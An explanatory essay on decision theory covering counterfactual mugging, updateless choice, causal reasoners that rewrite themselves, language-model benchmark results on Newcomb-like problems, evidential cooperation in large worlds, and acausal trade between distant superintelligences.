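Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $5 and refusing loses you nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains that you should refuse under both CDT and EDT. A causal reasoner cannot affect how the coin fell, and an evidential reasoner already knows how it fell, so paying gives her no evidence of a better outcome. An updateless reasoner pays because paying is part of the policy that looked best before she saw the coin. If the predictor came back every week, a causal reasoner would also pay, to improve her chances in the next round.

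The predictor does not have to be very good. Suppose it is right about payers and refusers with the same probability, *p*. The policy of paying is then worth 500,000*p* − 2.5, and refusing is worth 500,000(1 − *p*), because the predictor sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying is better if *p* is above 0.5000025.

One objection is that someone who pays knows she is losing $5 and getting nothing for it. Defenders reply that the $5 was for an even chance of a million dollars, which she has already had and which people who refuse never had. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can agree that she should have bound herself beforehand to pay, but not that paying is rational if she did not. The two sides disagree about whether an outcome she knows did not happen should still count in her decision. Only $5 is at stake here, but the same reasoning leads a functional reasoner to take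 the box with the bomb in it.

Updateless choice matters for superintelligences because they would know so much. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game in which twenty people who think alike each send a letter that either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for the sender. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes, so players whose choices are closely correlated have good evidential reason to give. But suppose that before you post your letter, a postal worker whose forecasts are nearly always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will take. Your choice is now almost no evidence of theirs. You expect $2 if you give and $7 if you take, so you take. The other players hear similar forecasts and also take, so the forecasts come true.

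If the players had all resolved beforehand to give no matter what the postal worker told them, each could have had $38. A superintelligence could put itself in the players' position by modeling other agents well enough to know what they will choose. Its own choice would then no longer be evidence about theirs, so an ordinary evidential reasoner would have no reason left to cooperate.

### How far back to go

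A rule to follow the policy that looked best beforehand doesn't specify how long beforehand. Suppose you hear about the predictor's offer on Monday and assume that the coin is fair. On Tuesday you examine the coin and find that it lands heads 999,999 times in a million. On Wednesday it lands heads. Given what you believed on Monday, a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50. Given what you knew on Tuesday, its expected value was 0.000001 × $1,000,000 − 0.999999 × $5, or about −$4. Your preferences were the same all week, so they don't determine whether you should act on Monday's policy or Tuesday's.

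You could evaluate the choice using only what you knew before you heard of the predictor. But then you would also have to consider other predictors you might have met, including some who give a million dollars to people who refuse to pay. It is hard to say how likely you were to meet each one.

Choosing updatelessly is harder with mathematical facts than with coin flips. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with an even digit for heads and an odd one for tails. An AI that has computed the digit would have to choose as if it had not. But if it sets aside too much of its mathematics, it can no longer work out what any policy is worth. A workable starting point would have to leave out enough knowledge to preserve the correlation with other agents, while keeping enough to reach a decision in reasonable time. The right starting point may differ from one group of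 agents to another, so two superintelligences could both choose updatelessly and still adopt incompatible policies.

### What a causal reasoner would turn itself into

A superintelligence that follows CDT has an ordinary causal reason to change itself if it expects someone to predict it, because a predictor who examines it after the change will see the changed agent. This argument applies only to predictions that depend on the changed agent, though writers on the subject sometimes conclude from it that any sufficiently capable agent would end up with something like FDT.

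Here is an example with two predictors, each accurate enough that we can ignore their mistakes. The first copied the AI's code on Sunday and has already filled a pair of Newcomb boxes. The second will copy the code on Wednesday and then fill another pair. The AI knows this, and it can rewrite its decision procedure on Tuesday. On Friday it chooses from both pairs.

If the AI rewrites itself to take only one box from the Wednesday predictor's pair, it causes that predictor to put in the million, so it gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

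The Sunday predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the AI still takes both from that pair. The Sunday predictor could work out from the old code that the AI would rewrite itself this way, so it left the opaque box empty.

| | Sunday's boxes | Wednesday's boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that follows CDT and never changes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
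| AI that follows CDT and rewrites itself on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| AI that was a one-boxer all along | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

People in this debate call the rewritten agent "son of CDT". Soares and Fallenstein give the general rule that a causal reasoner at time *t* should from then on do whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning at *t*. Such an agent will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after *t* and badly in every one that began earlier.

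Whether an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will make itself cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy depends on when it can rewrite itself, even if its preferences stay the same. If it can do so before someone copies it, it will make itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If its first opportunity comes after the copying, it will leave itself as it is, because it treats the other copy's rewriting as independent of its own.

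Soares and Fallenstein use an example to show how expensive this gap can be. A researcher has the original code of a rich AI and a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The AI can stop the virus only by paying him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the AI has a chance to change itself so that it would refuse. If it were the sort of AI that would make this change, he could tell from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal reasoner thinks it can't influence his forecast, because the forecast is based on its old code. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing to pay costs the AI $50 million more than paying. So it stays willing to pay, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid a change that would make it refuse.

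Soares and Fallenstein think that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but an evidential reasoner would make commitments in different cases than a causal reasoner would. In Oesterheld's comparison of the two on counterfactual mugging, a causal reasoner would commit to paying only if the predictor will model a future version of her. An evidential reasoner would commit even if the predictor used an old model, as long as she does not yet know how the coin landed. An AI that followed EDT would take one box from each of the pairs above without rewriting itself.

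A causal reasoner might also one-box with the Sunday predictor if she suspects that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, her choice causes the real boxes to be full or empty. Oesterheld notes that CDT may therefore recommend one-boxing, provided that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. With the usual sums, she would need to assign only about a 0.1% chance to being the simulation. But this works only if the predictor runs simulations detailed enough to leave her unsure whether she is one.

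### Agents it never touches

Now suppose the other agent is so far away that no signal can ever pass between it and our AI. Any expectations it has about minds like our AI come from general considerations. It never reads the AI's code, so rewriting that code on Tuesday has no effect on what the agent expects or does.

Suppose the AI could give up 1 unit of utility to help this agent, and the agent could do the AI a favour worth 100 units in return. Let *r* be the AI's probability that the distant agent helps. The AI's expected utility is 100*r* − 1 if it helps and 100*r* if it doesn't. Son of CDT uses the same *r* in both cases, as a CDT agent would, so it does not help. It also gains nothing by becoming an agent that helps, because no distant agent will ever detect the change.

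Oesterheld reaches this conclusion even though he argues for cooperation with distant agents. He grants that a causal reasoner's commitments do not extend to agents elsewhere in a large universe, unless those agents derive from a future version of it. There is a partial exception under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps branching and every branch is real. The versions of the AI in branches that split off after Tuesday all descend from the rewritten code, so the AI has a causal reason to make them cooperate with one another. It would also have a causal reason to impress any civilization that will one day observe it.

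General capability alone therefore does not produce acausal trade. A superintelligence that follows CDT could understand every argument in this literature, correctly predict what FDT's followers would do, and still decline to join them. More intelligence would make it better at finding acts with good causal consequences, and it would judge any proposed replacement for CDT by its causal consequences too. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that developers cannot leave the machine to work out decision theory later.

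However, the argument applies only to an AI that follows CDT so strictly that it judges changes to itself by CDT alone. A system that revised its principles in response to philosophical arguments, as people sometimes do, might abandon CDT without any causal incentive. An AI that already acts on evidential or logical connections would not have to rewrite itself. So we still need to know which kind of AI developers are likely to create.

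### Commitment

The proposal to reinterpret FDT as a theory of commitment, mentioned earlier in connection with the bomb, starts from the reasons a causal reasoner already has to change how she will decide in future. Everyone agrees that if a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, you should bind yourself in advance not to pay. You could make a separate commitment for every case like this, or a single general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how to make your future self act irrationally when that helps you overall.

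This makes paying the $5 easier to understand, because the payer does not have to believe that her choice affects a world where the coin landed tails.

A commitment can only influence predictions made after it. To satisfy the Sunday predictor, you would have to honour a commitment you never made but would have wanted to make, and a causal reasoner has no reason to start doing that on Tuesday. A defender of the proposal can reply that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has modelled a person closely enough to distinguish someone who will one day make the general commitment from someone who has always followed FDT. It could matter for an AI, because its developers may keep old copies of its code.

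The proposal also leaves open how to judge which commitments are good. If you judge them by what they cause, you will never commit to helping an agent you cannot affect, but you may well do so if you judge them by what they indicate. Someone who adopts commitment theory therefore still has to choose between causal and evidential reasoning before she can say anything about distant superintelligences. She also has to be able to keep the commitment. A program could rewrite itself to do this, but whether a person could do it with a bomb in front of her is a psychological question.

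### What language models answer

Language models offer some evidence about the kinds of agent developers are creating. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez introduced a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that researchers now use as a benchmark, DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, and random guessing gets about 40% of them right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answer.

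One capability question is whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before playing a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The mask could help if she is an evidential reasoner. She would take both boxes if she saw the million dollars, so an accurate predictor would leave it out. With the mask on, she will take only one box, so the predictor will put the million dollars in it. One of the attitude questions is whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself who chooses after you without seeing your choice.

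Current models do well on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. So if such a model acted like a causal reasoner, ignorance of the theories would not explain that.

Models' attitudes mostly lean away from CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which all the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion ("thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability). The test lacked the thousands of repetitions that a rigorous one would need, and the models may have picked up these answers from people who write about decision theory online, many of whom are one-boxers. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Among the models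 Anthropic compared, those that did better on the capability questions also agreed with EDT more often, and the relationship was close to linear.

But FDT gives the same answer as EDT to almost all the questions on this benchmark, so agreement with EDT there does not support EDT in particular. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT. In comments on the same post, the benchmark's creators reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. After they set aside some that also measure other things, 17 remained. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these, so the model was departing from both. Ordinary EDT differed from both its updateless version and FDT on only two. The creators tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately. For now, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model would pay in a counterfactual mugging.

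The questions that the creators set aside show how an answer can mislead. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user when it notices that a program she has written will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But a committed evidential theorist could say the same if he thought that assistants shouldn't bother people with decision theory.

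A model's answer about a hypothetical choice is also weak evidence of what it would do if it were acting for someone and had to notice for itself that it was dealing with a copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests conduct more directly, by checking whether signals of similarity lead models to cooperate, and finds that they can. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Cooperation in such an experiment does not show why the model cooperated. It might be treating its choice as evidence of what the other model will do, or it might simply favor agents that resemble it.

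*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that connects how a model acts with the opinions it states. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each scores 1, and if both defect, each scores 0. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other loses 1. A model that cooperates with probability *r* therefore scores *r* on average against a copy, so it does best by always cooperating.

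The training nevertheless favours defection. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 8 cooperate and 8 defect, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection, even though the group's average would be higher if every response cooperated. In effect, it compares responses as a causal reasoner would, holding the other players' choices fixed.

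After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On 24 of DTBench's 130 attitude questions, it switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it switched the other way. Before training, Kimi agreed in 0 of 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. Yet mentioning the forum *Less Wrong* brought back its old opinion. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training.

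The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The change in Kimi's answers suggests that further training might change these answers too. The researchers think it very unlikely that any company would train a commercial model on games as artificial as theirs. They expect that weaker pressure of the same kind could arise wherever developers train models to compete with one another, but they have no good estimate of how strong it would be.

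## Cooperation with similar agents in a very large universe

Treating our choices as evidence about what other agents will do seldom changes how we should act on Earth. We can usually watch people, talk to them or refuse to deal with them again, and this tells us more about what they will do than our own decision does. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that such evidence can change what we should do once we consider agents too far away to observe. The universe is probably vast, and it probably contains agents who think about such choices as we do but want other things. If our choice is evidence about theirs, then helping with what they want gives us reason to expect that more of them will help with what we want. This is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld originally called multiverse-wide superrationality.

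Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and you live somewhere with very little of it left. You can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or build a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about those things. Far away, somebody who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If you each work on what the other cares about, you both end up with much more of what you want. You cannot make a deal with her, but if she thinks as you do, your decision to help is evidence that she will decide to help too.

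Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) needs only the general belief that many agents reason in a similar way to you. You don't have to simulate any particular agent or know anything specific about it. In acausal trade, each party needs a model of the other so that it can make its help depend on what the other would do. Oesterheld therefore thinks humans can use ECL, whereas writers usually discuss acausal trade between superintelligences. The agents you help also need not be the ones who help you. Even if you can't do anything for the agents who can do most for you, you still gain by helping somebody else if your choice is evidence about theirs.

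You also can't make an exception for yourself. Oesterheld imagines a man called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate except people called Dennis. If Dennis's reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that similar agents are exempting themselves too, such as a woman called Dana who makes an exception for people called Dana.

### Is the universe large enough?

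Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that space is infinite in the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Another popular theory, eternal inflation, implies many universes with different physical constants. The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics also implies a great many agents, and in informal polls between 10% and 50% of physicists accept it. Even a small universe could contain many civilizations that never meet, if it repeatedly expands and collapses.

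The view that the universe is very large and contains many similar agents is inferred from physical theories, and nobody has found life beyond Earth. But a person who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the universe is very large may still have reason to act as though it is, because her choices matter far more if many other agents' choices are correlated with hers. This depends on her values. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of everyone who exists would have more influence in a small universe, so she should act as though she lives in one.

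### The arithmetic

Let *c* be what it costs you to help other agents' values, and let *b* be what each cooperating agent adds to yours. Suppose there are *N* agents, and your decision to help raises each one's probability of cooperating by *d*. You should then expect *N* × *d* extra cooperators, so helping is worth it if:

*N* × *d* × *b* > *c*

If *N* is a billion, *d* is one in a million and *b* is 0.01*c*, you expect 1,000 extra cooperators, who add 10*c* to your values. After you subtract the cost, you are 9*c* better off. The result is very sensitive to *d*:

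| Change in each agent's probability of cooperating (*d*) | Expected change in cooperators | Net result for you |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in a million | +1,000 | +9*c* |
| +1 in 10 million | +100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −*c* |
| −1 in a million | −1,000 | −11*c* |

A large *N* makes up for a small positive *d*, but not for a *d* of zero. If *d* is negative, a larger universe makes helping worse.

A *d* of one in a million can also mean two things. If your influence on each of a billion agents is mostly independent of your influence on the others, you can be fairly sure of getting about 1,000 extra cooperators. This is why Oesterheld denies that ECL is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge prize. But if you doubt that you have any such influence at all, you might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion agents follow your lead, and that otherwise none of them do. The expected number of extra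 cooperators is still 1,000, but you will almost certainly get none.

Oesterheld thinks *d* is unlikely to be negative. A few eccentric agents might reason as we do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason why evolution would produce many of them. There is also a mathematical limit on how opposed agents can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing, so a large group can't all be opposed to one another. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between two agents in a group of *n*, which measures how far their choices move together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). An average agent's total covariance with a billion others can therefore reach 250 million but can't fall below −1/4. This is a good reason to doubt that the average agent is strongly opposed to the rest. But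 you might not be average, and the limit doesn't rule out a total close to zero.

### Settling on a compromise

It usually isn't as obvious how to help as it is in the example of art and suffering, because agents differ in what they want and in what they can do. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who think alike, can't communicate and can send each other cake. The first player likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. Many different exchanges would leave all three better off, and the players' similarity doesn't determine which one they should choose.

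Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities, after putting them on a common scale. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agrees that all cooperators have to maximize the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But he objects to choosing the weights by rescaling utilities, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated.

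This can happen with the cakes if we scale utilities so that owning all six is worth the same to each player, and then maximize the sum. You get all the vanilla and the second player gets all the strawberry. The third player gets nothing, because each flavour is worth more to one of the other two.

Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem. This needs a set of outcomes that the players could bring about together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if there is no compromise. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome where the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point is highest. If the players would otherwise keep their own cakes, the results are as follows, with each player's less preferred flavour worth 1 per cake (either flavour, for the third player):

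| | You | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own cake | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Highest sum of scaled utilities | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Agents in ECL don't bargain with each other. Treutlein suggests that because the Nash solution follows from plausible axioms, agents who can't communicate might all settle on it as a Schelling point, an option each chooses because it expects the others to choose it.

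### Not knowing who is out there

Unlike the cake players, distant agents don't know one another's preferences, so Treutlein gives each agent a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent of type *t* believes that any other given agent has type *t′* with probability p(*t′* | *t*). Treutlein assumes that every agent follows EDT and makes a single decision. He also assumes that agents in different places contribute separately to what each type values, so that the contributions can be added up. This second assumption fits someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, but not someone who cares about average happiness.

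When there are many agents, what you do for your own values in your own corner of the universe hardly affects the total. A compromise then benefits type *t* if:

Σ p(*t′* | *t*) × (what type *t′* adds to *t*'s values by compromising) ≥ p(*t* | *t*) × (what type *t* gives up by compromising)

The sum is over all types other than *t*. The right-hand side includes a loss that the simple formula above left out. Some distant agents share your values, and if your choice is evidence about what they do, then your helping others is evidence that they will also do less for what you care about. If the example with a billion agents also includes 20 million who share your values and whose choices are just as closely tied to yours, you still expect to gain 10*c*, but you should also expect 20 more agents with your values to give up *c* each. Adding your own *c* makes the total loss 21*c*, so you should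 not help. With these numbers, helping is worthwhile only if fewer than 9 million other agents share your values.

As the numbers grow, *d* matters less, because it multiplies both the gains and the losses. The case for helping then depends on how common your values are compared with those of the agents who might help you, and on how little each side must give up to help the other. That case is weaker if you correlate more strongly with agents who share your values than with agents who don't. If everyone correlated with you shares your values, there is nobody to trade with. Oesterheld doubts that correlation is this limited, because agents with any values can follow EDT.

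The gains can also shrink quickly as agents become less confident that the other type exists. One simple case has two types of agent, each equally confident that the other exists. Each agent divides its resources between the two sets of values, and spending four times as much on something achieves only twice as much.

| Probability that another agent has the other type | Share of resources each agent spends on the other type's values | Gain from cooperating |
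|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When each type thinks the other is rare, it expects fewer agents to help it, and each of those agents spends less on helping. Treutlein finds that the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability assigned to the other type. He calls this a "double decrease", after earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources. The case for ECL is therefore strongest for values that a little effort would largely satisfy.

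### What the model leaves open

In a standard equilibrium of this game, where no player can do better by changing only her own choice, every agent pursues only its own values. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is best given what she can infer from it about the other players' acts. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on the standard equilibrium for some players and harms none is also a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution when the standard equilibrium is the disagreement point. So evidential reasoners can cooperate without inconsistency, but the theorem also covers a huge number of other compromises and gives them no reason to expect that distant agents will pick the same one.

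It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be, since the agents never actually negotiate. It could be what each agent would do if it cared only about its own values, or what each would do to strengthen its bargaining position. In the second case, the compromise can leave some agents worse off than they would be without cooperation.

Some agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Treutlein shows that this can happen with the Nash solution. Under his assumption that contributions add up, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave, provided that a group expects the others to respond in the way that is worst for it while still pursuing their own interests efficiently. If the group instead expects the others to go back to working for their own values, there may be no stable compromise. Treutlein also assumes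 that all agents start from the same prior probabilities over types, and he does not explain where the correlations between agents come from.

### Acting on a theory you doubt

All of this seems irrelevant to someone convinced of causal decision theory (CDT). *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (including Oesterheld and Treutlein), argues that it may still be relevant to someone who is only fairly sure that CDT is correct.

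They use a version of Newcomb's problem for altruists. The transparent box contains one dose of a life-saving cure. The opaque box contains ten doses if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected you to leave the other box behind, and otherwise nothing. By EDT, taking one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By CDT, taking both saves one more life. If you give EDT a 1% chance of being right and weight each theory's stakes by its probability, you should take both boxes:

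- in favour of one box: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives
- in favour of both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives

Suppose other altruists face the same problem, and if you take one box, each of them is one percentage point more likely to do so. Each altruist adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT but nothing to the stakes under CDT, because you don't cause their choices. With 1,025 of them, the stakes under EDT reach 99 lives. Weighted by your 1% credence in EDT, that is 0.99 lives, which equals the weighted stakes under CDT. With more than 1,025, you should take one box, even though you are 99% sure that CDT is right.

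People already seem to weight the theories like this, which is one reason to do it. MacAskill and colleagues ask you to imagine that, before you choose, you can pay $5 to read a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct. When lives are at stake, it would be reckless not to pay. But neither theory gives its followers a reason to buy the book, because they think they already know what to do. Buying it makes sense only if you should take your uncertainty about the theories into account.

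MacAskill and colleagues argue that lives saved according to EDT and lives saved according to CDT can be compared on the same scale, because the theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good it is to save a life. They also give a case in which this scale doesn't favour EDT, in response to the possible objection that it does so from the start. You can take a box with $10,000 for charity, and perhaps $20,000 from a second box. An evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes your charity's work. Because your twin's choice always matches yours, the twin halves the stakes under EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, but leaves them at $10,000 under CDT.

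MacAskill and colleagues have no full answer to another objection. If you are unsure which decision theory is right, you should also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. Perhaps you should just follow the theory you find most likely, in which case the wager doesn't apply. You would need a further theory to decide between these approaches, and another to decide between those further theories. They assume that this regress has a solution.

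The wager can also favor following EDT when you are almost certain that EDT is false. Bostrom estimates that Earth could sustain 10^16 future human lives. If that many people were correlated with you as closely as the 1,025 altruists, a credence in EDT of about one in a quadrillion would be enough. Many people think it is fanatical to let such a remote possibility settle what you do. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that refusing to be fanatical is worse. For example, your ranking of two options would then sometimes have to depend on events you can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. If Wilkinson is right, fanaticism is no objection to the wager, or to any other argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff.

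Someone who gives EDT a 20% chance of being right doesn't need to settle this, and philosophers are so divided over Newcomb's problem that it is hard to justify giving EDT only one chance in a quadrillion. But the wager is only a reason to do what EDT recommends. In the example, everybody wants to save lives. Whether EDT recommends helping agents with different values depends on the comparison in Treutlein's model, and the wager would give a mistaken answer there as much weight as a correct one.

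### How much like us are they?

The size of *d* is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody has a way to measure it. There is a little evidence about humans. When Hofstadter ran his cooperation game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, though he had expected most of them to see that they would all reason alike. One defector, Scott Buresh, had assumed that the others thought just as he did. Because he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that he would make more money by defecting. So even people who believe they think alike can disagree about what that implies.

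Oesterheld also cites Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. People defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. We would see this pattern if some people treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's until they knew what the other player had done, though the usual explanation is that people were reasoning badly. Oesterheld concludes that most people don't have strong intuitions of this kind, so the decisions of someone who acts on ECL correlate only weakly with the average person's.

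Oesterheld's general rule is that if you do something only for a certain reason, your act is no evidence about what agents who don't care about that reason will do. A person who helps distant agents because of ECL therefore gets evidence about others who take ECL seriously, but not about those who have never heard of it or who laugh at it. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us in this respect. The rest could still be very numerous, and it doesn't matter that the others get some help without helping in return.

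Superintelligences are a harder case, though their help would be worth the most because they would have most of the resources. A human who decides to cooperate after reading a few papers is reasoning very differently from a mind that has worked out all of decision theory and surveyed the likely kinds of civilization. Such a mind might reach the same conclusion for reasons no human has thought of, and then we could infer little about its choice from ours. It might also already know what creatures like us decide. In that case, like the players who heard the postal worker's forecast, it would have reason to cooperate only if it chose updatelessly.

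Defenders of ECL can avoid some of this by including other agents in our position, such as civilizations that are about to build powerful AI and must decide what it will care about. Our choice is more plausibly evidence about theirs, and their AIs could then do the helping. But the argument then also requires those civilizations to succeed in building AIs that do what they intended.

We should count agents only if they also care about what happens in places they will never see, and if we can work out roughly what they want and provide it here. We can do nothing for a distant agent who wants only to live longer. Critics argue that we know too little about alien values to act on them. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth already want many different things, so we have no reason to assume that ours are the common values.

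### Infinite totals

An infinite universe would contain infinitely many agents just like you. Ordinary addition then can't distinguish saving more lives each from saving fewer, even though having so many similar agents seems to make the argument as strong as it could be. If infinitely many altruists each save ten lives, the total is the same infinity as if they each save one, so EDT with ordinary addition would be indifferent between the two.

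MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected value of acts in larger and larger regions of space and time around you. If one act has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size, it is better. By this test, it is better for correlated agents to save ten lives each than one each, as long as they outnumber opposed agents in every large enough region. As the region grows, the stakes keep growing under EDT but stay the same under CDT, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for the wager.

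This rule is awkward because it depends on where people are. If the same people with the same lives were rearranged so that those whom the opposed agents save were all closer to you than those whom the correlated agents save, the rule would recommend the opposite choice, although nobody would be any better or worse off. Rules that avoid this tend to leave a great many infinite worlds impossible to compare. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably end up with a view that supports the wager. Infinite worlds are a problem for anyone who wants to do the most good, but ECL can't set the problem aside because it needs a large universe.

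### When the sign is unknown

Someone may not even be able to tell whether helping distant agents would do more good than harm by her own values. Perhaps she can only narrow *d* down to between minus one in a million and plus one in a million. With the numbers from the first table, the result of helping is then between −11*c* and +9*c*, and she has no basis for thinking one end more likely than the other. Philosophers call this cluelessness. A bigger universe widens the range without helping her locate the true value within it.

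MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be a striking coincidence if correlated and opposed agents cancelled out exactly. They are right, so the total is probably far from zero, but it could still be negative. To argue that it is positive, they rely on an inductive inference that unless you have reason to think you are special, you should expect others who reason as you do to choose as you do. That is plausible for a simple choice between two boxes, but less so for a choice such as whether to fund art or animal welfare, where it isn't obvious what a distant agent would have to do for its act to count as the same as yours.

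If our choices are evidence about distant agents, then so is the choice to ignore ECL and carry on as usual, and we know just as little about what that choice indicates. Cluelessness is therefore no reason to prefer carrying on as usual, but it does undermine confident claims that ECL favours a particular project.

### What proponents recommend

Oesterheld thinks people who accept ECL should encourage others on Earth to cooperate, since both sides of a local conflict may hold values that are common elsewhere. He also thinks they should promote moral reflection and respect for a range of values, and avoid campaigns that shift their society towards their own values at the expense of other common ones, because such a campaign is evidence that distant agents are campaigning in the opposite direction. Many people would support most of this advice without having heard of ECL, so following it does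 little harm if the argument fails.

His most distinctive recommendation is to make sure that future superintelligences reason correctly about decision theory. He thinks this may be most important because they would be much better than we are at working out what distant agents want. He prefers it to building in a concern for alien values directly. If ECL turned out to be mistaken, an AI with alien values would be much worse for us than one with our own, whereas an AI that worked out the compromise for itself could discover that there was nobody to cooperate with, and stop. Developers would still have to give it good values to start with, because each civilization's original values help determine the compromise. Treutlein notes that efforts to promote ECL could backfire by making other risks from advanced AI worse.

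Oesterheld also calls for more research, but he thinks researchers should commit themselves to cooperating before they investigate whether distant agents cooperate. Someone who found out the answer could no longer treat her own choice as evidence about what those agents choose.

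## Bargains between agents that predict each other

Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between two particular agents, each acting on its prediction of the other, whereas ECL relies on similarity between agents. *Acausal trade* (Fox, 2012) describes agents that cooperate although they cannot communicate with or influence each other, and may not be certain that the other exists.

Imagine two superintelligences so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. A wants statues, but its region has rich soil and hardly any stone. B wants orchards, and its region has plenty of stone and hardly any soil. A trade would go like this:

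1. A infers, from physics and from what it knows about how intelligence arises, that an agent like B probably exists.
2. A models B and concludes that B wants orchards and could carve statues cheaply.
3. A works out whether B's carving depends on A's planting. It does if B has modelled A as well and carves only for agents that it predicts will plant.
4. If so, A plants an orchard.

B goes through the same steps about A.

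Most of the difficulty is in step 3. If B would carve regardless of what A did, or would never carve, A would gain nothing by planting. So A needs some reason to think that B's prediction would have been different if A had decided differently, and B needs the same kind of reason about A's prediction. In acausal trade both sides have to predict, because neither ever sees what the other did. Only the driver has to predict in Parfit's desert case, because the traveller can see that she has been rescued before she pays.

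The traders don't have to resemble each other, any more than Newcomb's predictor has to resemble you. Unlike someone who acts on ECL, they can also refuse to help agents that wouldn't help them in return.

### Programs that read each other

If A and B each try to predict the other by simulation, A's simulation of B must include B's simulation of A, which must include another simulation of B, and so on without end, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

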